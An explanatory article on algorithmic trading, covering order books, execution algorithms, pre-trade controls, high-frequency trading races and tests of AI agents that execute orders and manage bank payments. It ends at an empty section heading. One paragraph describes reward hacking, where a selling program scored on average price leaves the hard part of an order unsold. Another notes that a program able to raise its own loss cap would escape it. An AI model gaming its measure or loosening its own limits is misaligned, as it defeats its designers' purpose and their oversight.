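# Delegating fast, rule-based financial decisions to algorithms, and where to stop

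## What does a trading algorithm decide, and what do people still decide?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price, size or handling of orders, with little or no human action on each order. Exchanges began to move orders by computer in the 1970s. Pension funds, banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms now use such programs for jobs ranging from selling a block of shares over an afternoon to quoting prices many times a second. In the best-known form, high-frequency trading, firms trade in large volume, hold positions only briefly and depend on very low latency (the delay between an event and a trading system's response to it).

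People still decide what a fund should own. They also write or buy the trading programs, choose which ones to run and set limits on them. How much a program decides within those limits varies considerably, and the variation is easiest to see where buy and sell orders are matched.

### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*. An order book is the list of waiting buy and sell orders for an asset, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A waiting order to buy is a bid, and a waiting order to sell is an offer. Here is a small invented one:

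| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $10.04 | 700 |
| Offer | $10.03 | 600 |
| Offer | $10.02 | 400 |
| Bid | $10.00 | 300 |
| Bid | $9.99 | 500 |
| Bid | $9.98 | 800 |

Every line in the table shows limit orders. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept, and it waits in the order book if nobody will yet trade at that price. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, which is two cents here.

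Now a seller sends a market order for 800 shares, an order to trade at once at the best prices available. The exchange's computer matches 300 shares with the bid at $10.00 and the other 500 with the bid at $9.99. The seller receives $7,995, which is $5 less than if all 800 had sold at $10.00. No bids remain at either price, so the highest bid is now $9.98, the spread has doubled to four cents, and the midpoint between bid and offer has fallen from $10.01 to $10.00. Traders call a price change caused by a trade "price impact". A limit order to sell 800 shares at $9.99 would have had the same effect because, as Gould and colleagues point out, the two names only distinguish orders that match on arrival from orders that wait.

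A sale of 200 shares would not have changed the highest bid. Liquidity is how much can be bought or sold quickly without moving the price much, and this book has little of it. In a real book, market makers provide much of the liquidity. They continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker who buys 200 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 makes $4.

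Speed matters even in a market this simple. Most exchanges use *price-time priority*, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). Under this rule, the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Two market makers who both want to bid $10.00 therefore race to place their orders, and the one with lower latency gets the front of the queue.

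### One sale from start to finish

When a pension fund holds more of one company's shares than its investment policy allows, its portfolio manager might decide to sell 60,000 of them. Software may have flagged the excess, but the manager makes the decision, under a written policy that the fund's trustees approved.

The fund's dealer then writes a parent order, which covers the whole amount the investor wants to trade. According to *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the order must specify the stock, whether to buy or sell, the start and end times, and the total quantity. The dealer also picks an execution algorithm, usually one supplied by a broker, and may set a lowest acceptable price. The three bids in the table total 1,600 shares, so a single market order to sell 60,000 would fill all three and then continue into any lower bids.

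The execution algorithm avoids this by splitting the parent order into many small ones, known as child orders. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) describes the standard rules:

- Time-weighted average price (TWAP) trades equal slices at regular intervals. Over five hours, with one order a minute, the fund would sell 200 shares each time.
- Volume-weighted average price (VWAP) follows the historical pattern of trading, with larger slices at the hours when the market is usually busy.
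- Percentage of volume (POV) keeps the fund's sales at a constant share of whatever the market trades.

Splitting an order helps only if new bids arrive between slices. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) tests this in a simulated market by removing one component at a time. The square-root law is the observation that price impact grows roughly with the square root of an order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. In the simulation, the law held only when large traders split their orders and high-frequency traders refilled the book after each slice. The fund's execution algorithm therefore relies on other firms' algorithms, which the fund doesn't control. If the slices are regular, a faster trader can also detect the pattern and sell ahead of the fund.

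For each slice, the program also chooses between trading at once and waiting for a better price. Waiting can cost more. In Shen and colleagues' simulation using Shenzhen share prices, equal slices traded immediately did 3.28 basis points (hundredths of 1%) worse than the average midpoint price. Equal slices that waited at the better price, with any unfilled shares forced to trade in the last minute, did 4.99 basis points worse than that average.

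Next, a router sends each child order to a trading venue, subject to the broker's duty to seek a good result for the client. The router has a real choice of venue because only about 75–80% of EU share volume traded on order books between 2022 and 2025, according to ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator. A simple router picks only the venue, while a "smart" router may also change the order's size, price or timing. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide for national supervisors, treats only the smart kind as algorithmic trading.

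Before a child order leaves the broker, it has to pass the pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. EU rules require several:

- a price collar, which stops orders priced too far from the market;
- caps on the value and on the volume of an order;
- a cap on the number of messages sent;
- a throttle on repeated execution of the same strategy.

If the dealer had typed 600,000 instead of 60,000, each slice would have been 2,000 shares, which might have looked harmless alone. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the whole "parent" order as well as to each "child" slice, and to check the running total in case the program gets stuck in a loop. Traders may dismiss a "soft block", which is a warning. They may not override a "hard block" on their own or get around it by splitting the order into smaller pieces, and any change to its settings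 should involve the risk and compliance staff. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that many of the ten trading firms it covered ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

The buyer is probably another program, a market-making algorithm that buys the fund's 200 shares at its posted bid of $10.00. It then typically lowers both its bid and its ask slightly to attract buyers and discourage more sellers, and an inventory cap limits how many shares it can hold. Its quotes also pass through pre-trade controls. The program's owner chooses the stocks it quotes, its inventory cap and its capital. The better firms in the FCA review kept a list of all their algorithms, recording each one's purpose, owner, approved operators and, in some cases, risk settings.

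The exchange matches the two orders by its published priority rule, and it can pause trading if prices move too far too fast. The dealer watches the sale and can cancel the remainder, but nobody has approved any of the 300 child orders. Even if somebody had clicked "confirm" on each one, ESMA would still class the sale as algorithmic trading, because a program had determined the size and timing of the orders.

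### Four decisions that people can delegate

The fund delegated only the job of carrying out a decision. Its execution algorithm could sell a little sooner or later, but it could not buy, choose another company or sell more than 60,000 shares. If it makes a mistake within those limits, the fund gets a worse price on a sale it wanted anyway.

A firm delegates more when it lets a program quote prices. A market-making program has no parent order to complete, so its work has no natural end. It commits the firm's money whenever somebody accepts its price, and that person may have information about the share that the program lacks. For protection, the firm relies on the program to withdraw stale quotes quickly and on a cap on the program's inventory.

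A firm can also let a program choose the strategy, meaning what to buy or sell and when. In the example, the pension fund's manager made that choice. ESMA's examples include generating orders from market signals, rebalancing a portfolio automatically, and choosing between execution methods such as VWAP and TWAP. The definition excludes a program that only suggests a trade, as long as a person carries out the trade without an algorithm.

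Setting or changing the limits differs from the other decisions because the limits keep mistakes in those decisions small. A hard limit is a cap on position, loss or order flow enforced by software that the trading algorithm cannot change. A program may trade less within its limits when its risk measures rise, as many do, but if it could raise its own loss cap, the cap would not constrain it. The European guidance leaves this decision with people and expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the thresholds together. It also suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after any change to the thresholds or to the kill switch, the control that cancels the algorithm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones.

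### Fixed rules, fitted models and AI agents

How a program reaches a decision is separate from how much it decides. TWAP follows a fixed rule, so anybody who knows the parent order can work out on paper what the program will do at 2:15. A fitted model takes its numbers from past data. For example, it might use thousands of earlier trading days to estimate how prices tend to move after a certain pattern of orders, and adjust the next slice accordingly. People choose the data and the goal, but nobody writes the resulting rule line by line. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal without a person approving each step.

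Shen and colleagues tested all three on the same ten random parent orders for each trading day of April 2026, replayed against recorded prices. With immediate trading, equal slices did 3.28 basis points worse than the average midpoint, and a classic schedule from a mathematical model of trading costs did 2.93 worse. A fitted model built from decision trees did 3.10 worse, and a fitted neural network did 2.91 worse. A pair of language-model agents did best, at 2.76 worse with GPT-5.4 and 2.26 worse with DeepSeek-v4-flash.

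The best agent beat equal slices by 1.02 basis points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 2.12, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The simulation filled every order in full at the best quoted price and assumed that orders don't move later prices. It could therefore measure how well an agent timed its trades but not how well it limited price impact, which is the main reason for splitting an order.

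The design of the agent is as instructive as its score. One language model plans the whole order and another adjusts the quantity each minute, but a formula ties both to the equal-slice schedule. For an order divided into six time slots, the planner's share for each slot is

w = (1 − 0.3c) × 1/6 + 0.3c × m

where m is the share that the model's preference scores imply and c is its stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The scores have fixed bounds as well. Even at full confidence the model cannot push a slot below about 12% of the order or above about 30%, against 17% under equal slices. The second model can raise or lower the equal-slice quantity by half at most. The agent reasons in free text about where prices are heading, yet its authority is narrower than that of many market-making programs that follow fixed rules.

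The same distinctions apply outside trading. When a customer pays by card, the bank's software scores the purchase for signs of fraud in real time, typically with a fitted model, and declines it if the score is above a threshold the bank has chosen. Banks also use programs to time their outgoing payments, holding some back until enough money has come in to cover them. A broker's system may sell a borrower's collateral once its value falls below a level fixed in the contract. This last rule is simple, but the sale it triggers may be large and come at a bad time.

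### How much trading is automated

Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2025), estimates that algorithmic trading makes up about 85% of the country's trading in listed shares, 94% in futures on the SPI 200 share index and 46% in three-year government bond futures. In the same paper, ASIC proposes to define a trading algorithm as one that automatically determines one or more parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention", excluding systems that only route orders or process finished trades. ASIC does not say that its estimates use this definition. But under any similar definition, the pension fund's entire sale would count as algorithmic, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how many investment decisions machines make.

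The gap between 94% and 46% suggests that a single figure for "the market" means little. Older US data are similarly uneven. The US futures regulator (CFTC, 2019) separated automated orders from orders people entered by hand on a screen. From one two-year sample to the next, the automated share rose from 45.8% to 59.5% in livestock futures and from 53.5% to 67.1% in precious metals.

Estimates of high-frequency trading alone are lower and depend heavily on the method. The law firm CMS (2014), in *ESMA: High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, reports that the EU regulator examined 100 stocks in May 2013 and attributed 24% to 43% of the value traded to high-frequency firms, depending on how it identified them.

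Some figures used to measure automation measure something else. In a 2025 survey by the trade magazine The TRADE (*Beyond the Data*), about 63% of hedge funds relied on algorithms for more than half of the value they traded. That is a share of the funds surveyed, not of market trading. In India, Mampatta (2026) reports, dealer-operated systems fell from over 60% of share turnover to about 25% in eleven years. Many of the investors behind that decline may simply have switched from phoning a broker to placing orders on a screen, in which case they still choose the price, size and timing themselves.

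## Why can some financial decisions be handed to a machine?

A patient dealer could still sell the pension fund's 60,000 shares by hand, as brokers did for decades. But a market maker who quotes prices by hand in a fast market loses money to traders who react sooner. Firms therefore have a strong reason to delegate quoting, but that doesn't make it safe, because a fast program can also repeat a mistake quickly. Whether a machine can take over a decision depends on other things, such as how clear the goal is, how often the decision recurs and how much one error can cost.

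### What a slow quote costs

Suppose a share is worth about $100.00, and a market maker bids $99.99 and offers 1,000 shares at $100.01. The half-spread, the distance from the midpoint to either price, is one cent, and the market maker earns roughly that on each share it trades with ordinary customers. Then news lifts the share's value to $100.05, making the offer stale, or out of date. If a faster trader buys all 1,000 shares before the market maker cancels the offer, the market maker loses four cents a share, or $40. At one cent a share, it has to trade 4,000 shares with ordinary customers to earn that back.

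The market maker could protect itself with a wider spread, but ordinary customers would then go to cheaper rivals. Cancelling its offer sooner works better, so when news arrives, the market maker races to cancel before other traders can buy.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found about one such race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Order-book records show only the winner of a race, so the researchers used the exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest price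 step an exchange allows), but races are frequent enough for these sums to matter. Six firms accounted for over 80% of all wins and losses.

Some financial decisions are made too fast for a person to take part in them. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 without the equipment's delay. A trading decision would take longer, because a person would also have to read a price and choose between responses.

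Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives the comparable figure for machines at Eurex, the German exchange operator's derivatives market. The exchange's equipment imposes a minimum of 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between an outgoing price message and a trader's response. In the most active products, about ten firms responded in under 2,830 nanoseconds. The fastest can begin sending a response while the price message is still arriving, then divert it to a discard address if the message doesn't matter. Pressing a button takes a person about 75,000 times as long as one of these responses. A trader who had to approve each cancellation would always be too late, so the trader has to approve the rule in advance.

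### Six conditions for delegation

A firm can check in advance whether a decision is suitable for a rule. The case for delegation holds when:

- people can state the goal as a number;
- feedback comes quickly;
- the decision recurs many times;
- a limit caps the loss from any one error;
- somebody can stop the action partway;
- the near future resembles the data behind the rule.

If a decision meets all six conditions, the firm can find out cheaply whether a rule works and survive the losses if it doesn't.

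Parts of this list appear in several works. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Danielsson (2023) says financial authorities should ask, among other things, whether an AI system has enough data, fixed rules and clear objectives. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that AI generally helps with day-to-day supervision, such as fraud control, because data are ample, the rules rarely change and mistakes do little harm. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also consider how easily someone can check and undo the result.

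Without a numerical goal, a program has to pursue a substitute. If a firm scores a selling program only on the average price of the shares sold, the program can improve its score by leaving the difficult part of the order unsold. Tomašev and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means high measured performance that defeats the designer's purpose. The problem is harder in financial crises. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that authorities can define their goal in advance only in very general terms, such as preventing the failure of important banks. The concrete aims emerge during the crisis, when political leaders weigh facts and interests that nobody could foresee.

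When feedback is slow, software can repeat an error many times before anyone notices it. A market maker sees within seconds whether the price moved against its last trade. A bank that grants a 25-year mortgage may wait years to learn that the decision was bad, and by then its software may have approved thousands more using the same flawed rule. Larrick and Feiler make the related point in *Expertise in Decision Making* that human experts learn from experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback.

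Repetition allows a firm to tell skill from luck. Suppose a new execution rule saves an average of one basis point per order, while chance moves the result of a typical order by ten basis points in either direction. By the usual statistical standard, the firm can distinguish the saving from chance when the average is twice its standard error, which here takes (2 × 10 / 1)² = 400 orders. A large broker might collect those in a day. By contrast, a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, according to figures that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, and each crisis differs in its details, so neither a program nor a person gets much practice at handling them.

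The stale quote shows why a loss cap matters. The market maker's mistake cost $40 because it offered only 1,000 shares; with 100,000 shares, it would have cost $4,000. Tomašev and colleagues class a financial trade as irreversible, unlike drafting an email. A firm can usually reverse a mistaken trade only by trading again at whatever price it can then get, so the cap has to work before the trade happens. It also has to cover total losses, since 10,000 errors of $40 each add up to $400,000.

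An execution algorithm like the pension fund's is easy to stop, but stopping is harder when one trade is meant to offset another. If a program has bought shares in one market but not yet sold the matching futures in another, halting it leaves its owner exposed to a price fall. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a simple kill switch would work for complex AI strategies that span several markets. They also warn that authorities could come to rely on an AI system for vital functions, so that switching it off would seem more dangerous than leaving it on.

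Everything else on the list depends on the future resembling the past. A rule with a clear goal and thousands of successful trades may still fail after a lasting change in the market.

### A rule written out in full

Selling a large block of shares meets these conditions well enough that a formula can set the whole schedule. In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) consider a trader who has to sell X shares within a time T. Selling slowly costs less on average than selling fast because it reduces price impact, but it is riskier because the price may fall before the trader finishes.

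In the model, the share price moves at random with volatility σ and has no trend. Each sale fetches less than the market price, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the speed of selling, at a rate η. Any schedule of sales then has an expected cost E and a variance V, which measures how widely the actual cost could differ from the expected one. The rule is to choose the schedule that minimises

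E + λV

where λ is the trader's aversion to risk. The solution states how many shares the trader should still hold at each time t:

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ ≈ √(λσ²/η)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, a standard function that grows almost exponentially. A larger κ means that more of the selling happens early. κ rises if the trader dislikes risk more or the share is more volatile, and falls if quick selling is more costly. As κ approaches zero, the formula gives equal slices, which is the TWAP rule.

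In Almgren and Chriss's example, a trader sells one million shares, priced at $50 each, over five days in one batch a day. The price typically moves 95 cents a day, and selling an extra 1% of the market's usual daily volume lowers the seller's price by 12.5 cents. If the trader's risk aversion, λ, is one millionth per dollar, κ is about 0.6 a day. Cutting λ to a quarter of that halves κ to 0.3. The table shows the schedule for each value, with equal daily sales for comparison. The last two rows are calculated from the model's cost formulas.

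| | No risk aversion (κ = 0) | Lower risk aversion (κ = 0.3) | Higher risk aversion (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold on day 1 | 200,000 | 291,000 | 454,000 |
| Sold on day 2 | 200,000 | 227,000 | 252,000 |
| Sold on day 3 | 200,000 | 183,000 | 143,000 |
| Sold on day 4 | 200,000 | 156,000 | 87,000 |
| Sold on day 5 | 200,000 | 143,000 | 64,000 |
| Expected cost | $663,000 | $697,000 | $905,000 |
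| Standard deviation of cost | $1,041,000 | $873,000 | $609,000 |

The trader with lower risk aversion pays $34,000 more on average than one who sells in equal slices, and reduces the standard deviation by $168,000. The faster schedule costs another $208,000 and reduces the standard deviation by a further $264,000. The first reduction costs much less per dollar of risk removed, and Almgren and Chriss show that this holds generally in their model. They conclude that only a trader who is completely indifferent to risk should sell in equal slices.

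The trader can calculate the entire schedule before the first sale because, in this model, past price changes don't help predict future ones. Repeating the calculation on day three would give the same plan for the remaining days. Real prices sometimes show short-lived patterns, but Almgren and Chriss calculate that the gain from exploiting them doesn't grow with the size of the order. On a large sale, that gain is therefore usually small compared with the cost of price impact, and a trader using a simple rule loses little by ignoring the patterns.

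People still have to decide on the sale, its deadline and λ, the weight the formula gives to risk. Almgren and Chriss call the evaluation of uncertainty "partly subjective", and a pension fund cannot work out from market data how much risk it ought to accept. Yet changing λ alone moves the first day's sale from 291,000 shares to 454,000.

The model is also a choice. It assumes that impact grows in proportion to selling speed. Almgren and Chriss adopt this assumption for convenience but consider it doubtful, and it doesn't fit the square-root law. It also leads to the same timetable for selling 10,000 shares as for selling 10 million. Their remedy is to use a different η for orders of different sizes, and a person has to estimate those values.

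Finally, somebody has to watch the market. For a scheduled event, such as an earnings announcement, Almgren and Chriss compute one schedule up to the announcement and another for each possible outcome. The trader then has to judge which outcome occurred. For unscheduled events, they advise watching for changes and reacting swiftly.

### Rules against discretion

On the faster schedule, the program sells 143,000 shares on day three whether the price rose or fell on day two. After a sharp fall, a human dealer might panic and sell everything at once, or keep the shares in the hope that the price recovers. A program with a fixed schedule does neither, and many people see this consistency as a benefit of delegation separate from speed.

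Psychology provides good evidence that consistency is valuable. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality-test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The cases came from 861 patients with independent diagnoses. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, estimating how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used no information that its clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas the clinician's judgments varied from case to case for no good reason.

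The study shows that consistency helps when a rule is roughly right and the task is stable, but not that every rule beats every person. The clinicians also weren't trading or risking their own money.

Applying a rule consistently also repeats its mistakes. If another company announces a takeover bid on the evening of day two, the schedule still sells 143,000 shares the next morning, although the fund would probably want to reconsider. A dealer who reads the news can see the problem, but the formula doesn't take news as an input. Goldberg's formulas had the same weakness, since they could use only the 11 scales.

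Unusual conditions are not always a reason for people to take over. Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing schools of thought about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only in a predictable environment whose patterns the expert has had the chance to learn. Confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. The fire commanders in Klein's research could draw on more than a decade of real and simulated fires. A dealer has seen few crashes, and probably forecasts prices in one no better than the program does. The dealer's narrower advantage is the ability to notice when something outside the formula has made its assumptions false.

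That favours letting the dealer pause the program for reasons the firm has agreed beforehand, such as a takeover bid or a faulty price feed. If the dealer could adjust every order on a hunch, the firm would lose the consistency it gained from the rule. Even a justified pause leaves the unsold shares exposed to the market.

### An AI agent managing a bank's payments

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so it isn't automatically as consistent as a fixed rule. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested how much this matters in a task outside trading. The economists work at the Bank of Canada and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

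Banks send each other large payments through real-time gross settlement systems, which settle each payment individually and immediately. To pay, a bank needs liquidity, which here means available money in its account at the central bank. It can obtain liquidity by pledging collateral. Holding more liquidity is costly, but holding too little delays payments, including urgent ones.

Aldasoro and Desai told o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to act as a bank's cash manager. They gave it no special training and ran each of three scenarios ten times, in separate sessions.

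In the simplest scenario, the bank had $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs. It still delayed them in every run as the researchers lowered the chance of the urgent payment from 50% to 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs at 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai interpret this as a stable precautionary motive, but it also means the model's choice barely changed with the odds. At a 0.5% chance, holding back $2 to protect a $10 payment makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar costs more than 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. The prompt gave no delay costs, so the scenario had no numerical goal and no single correct answer.

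In the second scenario, payments of $1 and $2 were waiting. The bank had a 90% chance of receiving $2, and there was a 50% chance that an urgent $10 payment would come up in the next period. The model sent the $1 and held the $2 in nine runs out of ten. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this was not the best choice. After sending either payment, the bank could cover the urgent $10 only if the incoming $2 arrived, so sending the $2 would have cleared more of the queue at the same risk.

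The third scenario did state costs. The model had to decide how much liquidity to obtain at the start of the day at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment was already waiting, an urgent $10 payment was likely, and two incoming $5 payments were each 99% certain. The model chose $5 in eight runs and more in the others. A simple calculation supports choosing $5, which costs 7.5 cents and leaves the bank short in fewer than 2% of cases, while $10 would cost 15 cents. The later GPT-5 gave consistent results in key scenarios.

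In a further test, GPT-5, in a mode that lets it operate a web browser, opened an online form, answered a series of multiple-choice questions about payments and submitted it without help. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag each payment, and it tended to ask for human review when it saw a possible fraud or operational fault. This is encouraging, although the form offered escalation as an answer. An agent handling a real payment queue would have to recognise without prompting that a transfer was unusual. Aldasoro and Desai also don't report how often the agent missed a problem or raised a false alarm.

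In a later summary, Aldasoro and Desai recommend starting with queues of non-urgent payments, keeping people involved, logging the agent's actions and preparing a fallback procedure. If the agent wrongly holds back a non-urgent payment, the bank can usually send it an hour later with little harm, but the bank may never recover $50 million that the agent releases to a fraudster.

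## What has automated trading done for ordinary markets, and at what cost?

A trading rule that works well for a firm may still hurt the people the firm trades with. Researchers usually judge the wider effect by trading costs, especially the spread, and by price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. Trading costs fell as computers took over, but most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to Aquilina and colleagues. Firms have kept spending heavily to become faster since then, but the benefit to investors is much harder to find.

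### Automated quotes in New York

Between early 2001 and the end of 2005, electronic messages for a typical large share on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 35 a minute to 250, while spreads narrowed. That doesn't show that algorithms narrowed them. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) removed the movements common to all shares and found that spreads were slightly wider where message traffic had grown unusually fast.

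Hendershott and colleagues needed a change that brought more algorithmic trading to some shares before others, and they found one at the New York Stock Exchange. A "specialist" ran the trading in each share there, and clerks had typed the best bid and offer into the system by hand. On 29 January 2003, the exchange began replacing the typing with software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. It started with six large, active shares, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched all the others on 27 May. Trading programs now received changes in the book at once, and message traffic in the most active fifth of shares rose by about 50%. The researchers followed 1,082 shares for eight months, comparing those that had the software with those still waiting for it.

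In the largest fifth of companies, the quoted half-spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points, from a typical level of about 5.3. The effective half-spread, which is the gap between the midpoint and the price traders actually got, narrowed by 0.17 basis points, saving 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. The number of shares on offer at the best price also fell, but by proportionally less than the spread, so even large traders probably benefited.

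The effective half-spread has two parts. One is the price impact, the amount by which the market moves against the market maker in the five minutes after a trade. The market maker keeps the other part, the realised spread. For each $100 fall in the value traded per message, which was the study's measure of more algorithmic trading, the changes in basis points were:

effective half-spread (−0.18) = realised spread (+0.35) + price impact (−0.53)

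Market makers lost much less to better-informed traders, probably because their programs corrected stale quotes sooner. But they kept about two-thirds of the saving. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to push market makers' revenues down. Their explanation is that few firms had good algorithms in 2003 and rivals needed time to build them.

Prices also adjusted to new information differently. Under the old system, when good news arrived, somebody often had to buy at the stale offer before the price rose. With automated quotes, more of the adjustment came from programs raising their offers before anyone traded.

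The study is strong evidence about the effects of replacing a clerk's keyboard with software, but weaker evidence about later changes. The main estimates showed no reliable change in spreads for smaller companies, perhaps because most of their shares switched on the same day, which left little to compare. The message count also doesn't separate market makers from the execution algorithms of pension funds. Nor does the study show whether a program that reacts in ten microseconds (millionths of a second) serves investors better than one that takes a thousand.

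### Do fast traders push prices the right way?

Suppose a pension fund's selling pushes a share from $10.00 to $9.97 although nothing about the company has changed. A fast trader who buys at $9.97 helps the price recover and spares the fund some of the cost, while one who sells alongside the fund pushes the price down further.

Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, tested which of these is more common. Nasdaq, the US exchange, gave them trades from 2008 and 2009 in 120 shares, marked to show when any of 26 high-frequency firms took part. Those firms accounted for about 42% of trading in the large shares and 18% in the small ones. The researchers split each share's price, second by second, into two components:

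p = m + s

Here p is the logarithm of the observed price, m is the lasting value, which changes only with new information, and s is a temporary error such as the three-cent dip. High-frequency firms tended to buy when m was about to rise and when s was negative, so on average they pushed prices towards lasting values. In large companies' shares, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a rise of 0.21 basis points in m. The effect came from orders that executed immediately. The firms tended to lose money to better-informed traders on their waiting orders, but the spread and the exchange's rebates more than covered those losses.

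The fast firms' advantage lasted three or four seconds at most. A pension fund that holds a share for years gains almost nothing from a price that is right three seconds sooner, and whoever sold to the fast firm just before the rise lost money. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge this cost to other investors. They couldn't observe how others would have traded without the fast firms, but they cite a study by Malinova, Park and Riordan that offers some evidence. After a change in message fees led high-frequency firms to cut back sharply, spreads widened and small investors paid more to trade.

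Later work gives more weight to limit orders, which wait in the market until someone trades against them. Research summarised by Imperial College London attributes 60–80% of price discovery to high-frequency traders, mainly through these orders. That fits the change in New York in 2003, when more information began to reach prices through quotes. The balance may differ elsewhere. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) studies a market dominated by small investors, using differences in how quickly the Shenzhen exchange's data channels delivered messages at the opening. Its strongest evidence of fast trading is for firms that trade against other people's quotes, rather than market makers, who post their own.

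### A race over news that everybody has

Economists have long understood why traders profit from private information. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) showed that traders on modern exchanges can also profit from information that many firms receive at the same moment.

The main example Budish and colleagues use is a pair of nearly identical investments: futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, traded in Chicago, and shares in a fund that holds the same companies, traded in New York. Over a minute the two prices move almost in step, but over a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second) one moves first, leaving quotes for the other out of date. A typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the profit on each opportunity barely changed. They estimate that trading on this gap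 is worth roughly $75 million a year.

Competition normally shrinks a profit like this, but it doesn't here because an exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one firm always comes first. In a simplified version of their model, N equally fast firms follow a share, and one of them posts a quote. When news moves the share's value by J, that firm tries to cancel its outdated quote while the other N − 1 try to trade at it, which traders call sniping. Each firm's message is equally likely to arrive first, so the quoting firm has only a 1 in N chance of cancelling in time. With ten firms, it loses the race nine times out of ten on average.

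Let h be the half-spread, and let a be the number of shares that ordinary customers trade between races for each share quoted. The expected profit per race, for each share quoted, is:

- from quoting: a × h − ((N − 1)/N) × (J − h)
- from sniping: (1/N) × (J − h)

Firms will switch between the two until both pay the same, which happens when

a × h = J − h

In the earlier example of a stale quote, the share's value jumped by five cents and the market maker needed four ordinary trades to recover the loss on each share sniped. Putting J = 5 and a = 4 into the equation gives a half-spread of one cent. The model has no other costs, so the whole cent compensates the market maker for the risk of being sniped.

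The number of firms, N, cancels out of the equation, and speed isn't in it, so the customer pays the same cent even if the number of firms doubles or all of them become twice as fast. But a firm that becomes slightly faster than the others wins every race, so each has a reason to keep buying microwave links, faster chips and space beside the exchange's computers. Budish and colleagues call this spending socially wasteful.

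### What the races cost investors

The futures example is hard to extrapolate from because it covers one trade among thousands. Aquilina and colleagues used London message records for a broader measure. They counted a race when at least two participants acted almost simultaneously on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

By that definition, races made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The winner of a typical race earned about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money based on the price a second later. The six most active firms did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes. Much of the money therefore moved from other market participants to those six firms.

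Aquilina and colleagues divide race profits by the value of all trading outside races, which gives a "tax" of 0.53 basis points. On the pension fund's sale of 60,000 shares at about $10, the tax is about $32. The average effective spread in London was just over 3 basis points, so a market design that ended the races could make trading about 17% cheaper if market makers passed on the saving. The researchers say this amount is too small for households saving for retirement to worry about. Large investors have more reason to care because they trade constantly.

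For the UK, the annual total is about £60 million. The researchers' worldwide estimate for shares is around $5 billion, but this is much less certain because it scales up nine weeks of London data from 2015. It also depends on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. With limits from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, the estimate runs from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. *Engineered Simultaneity*, a 2026 paper on US price feeds, notes that these were races at a single exchange, so the sum measures the cost of ranking orders by arrival time, not the profit from seeing US prices before the slower public feed delivers them.

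Nobody has repeated the count for most other markets. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds trades microseconds apart in data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and treats races as the leading explanation. But the public feed omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show who lost a race. Other explanations, such as batching inside the exchange's systems, remain possible.

### Trading in batches

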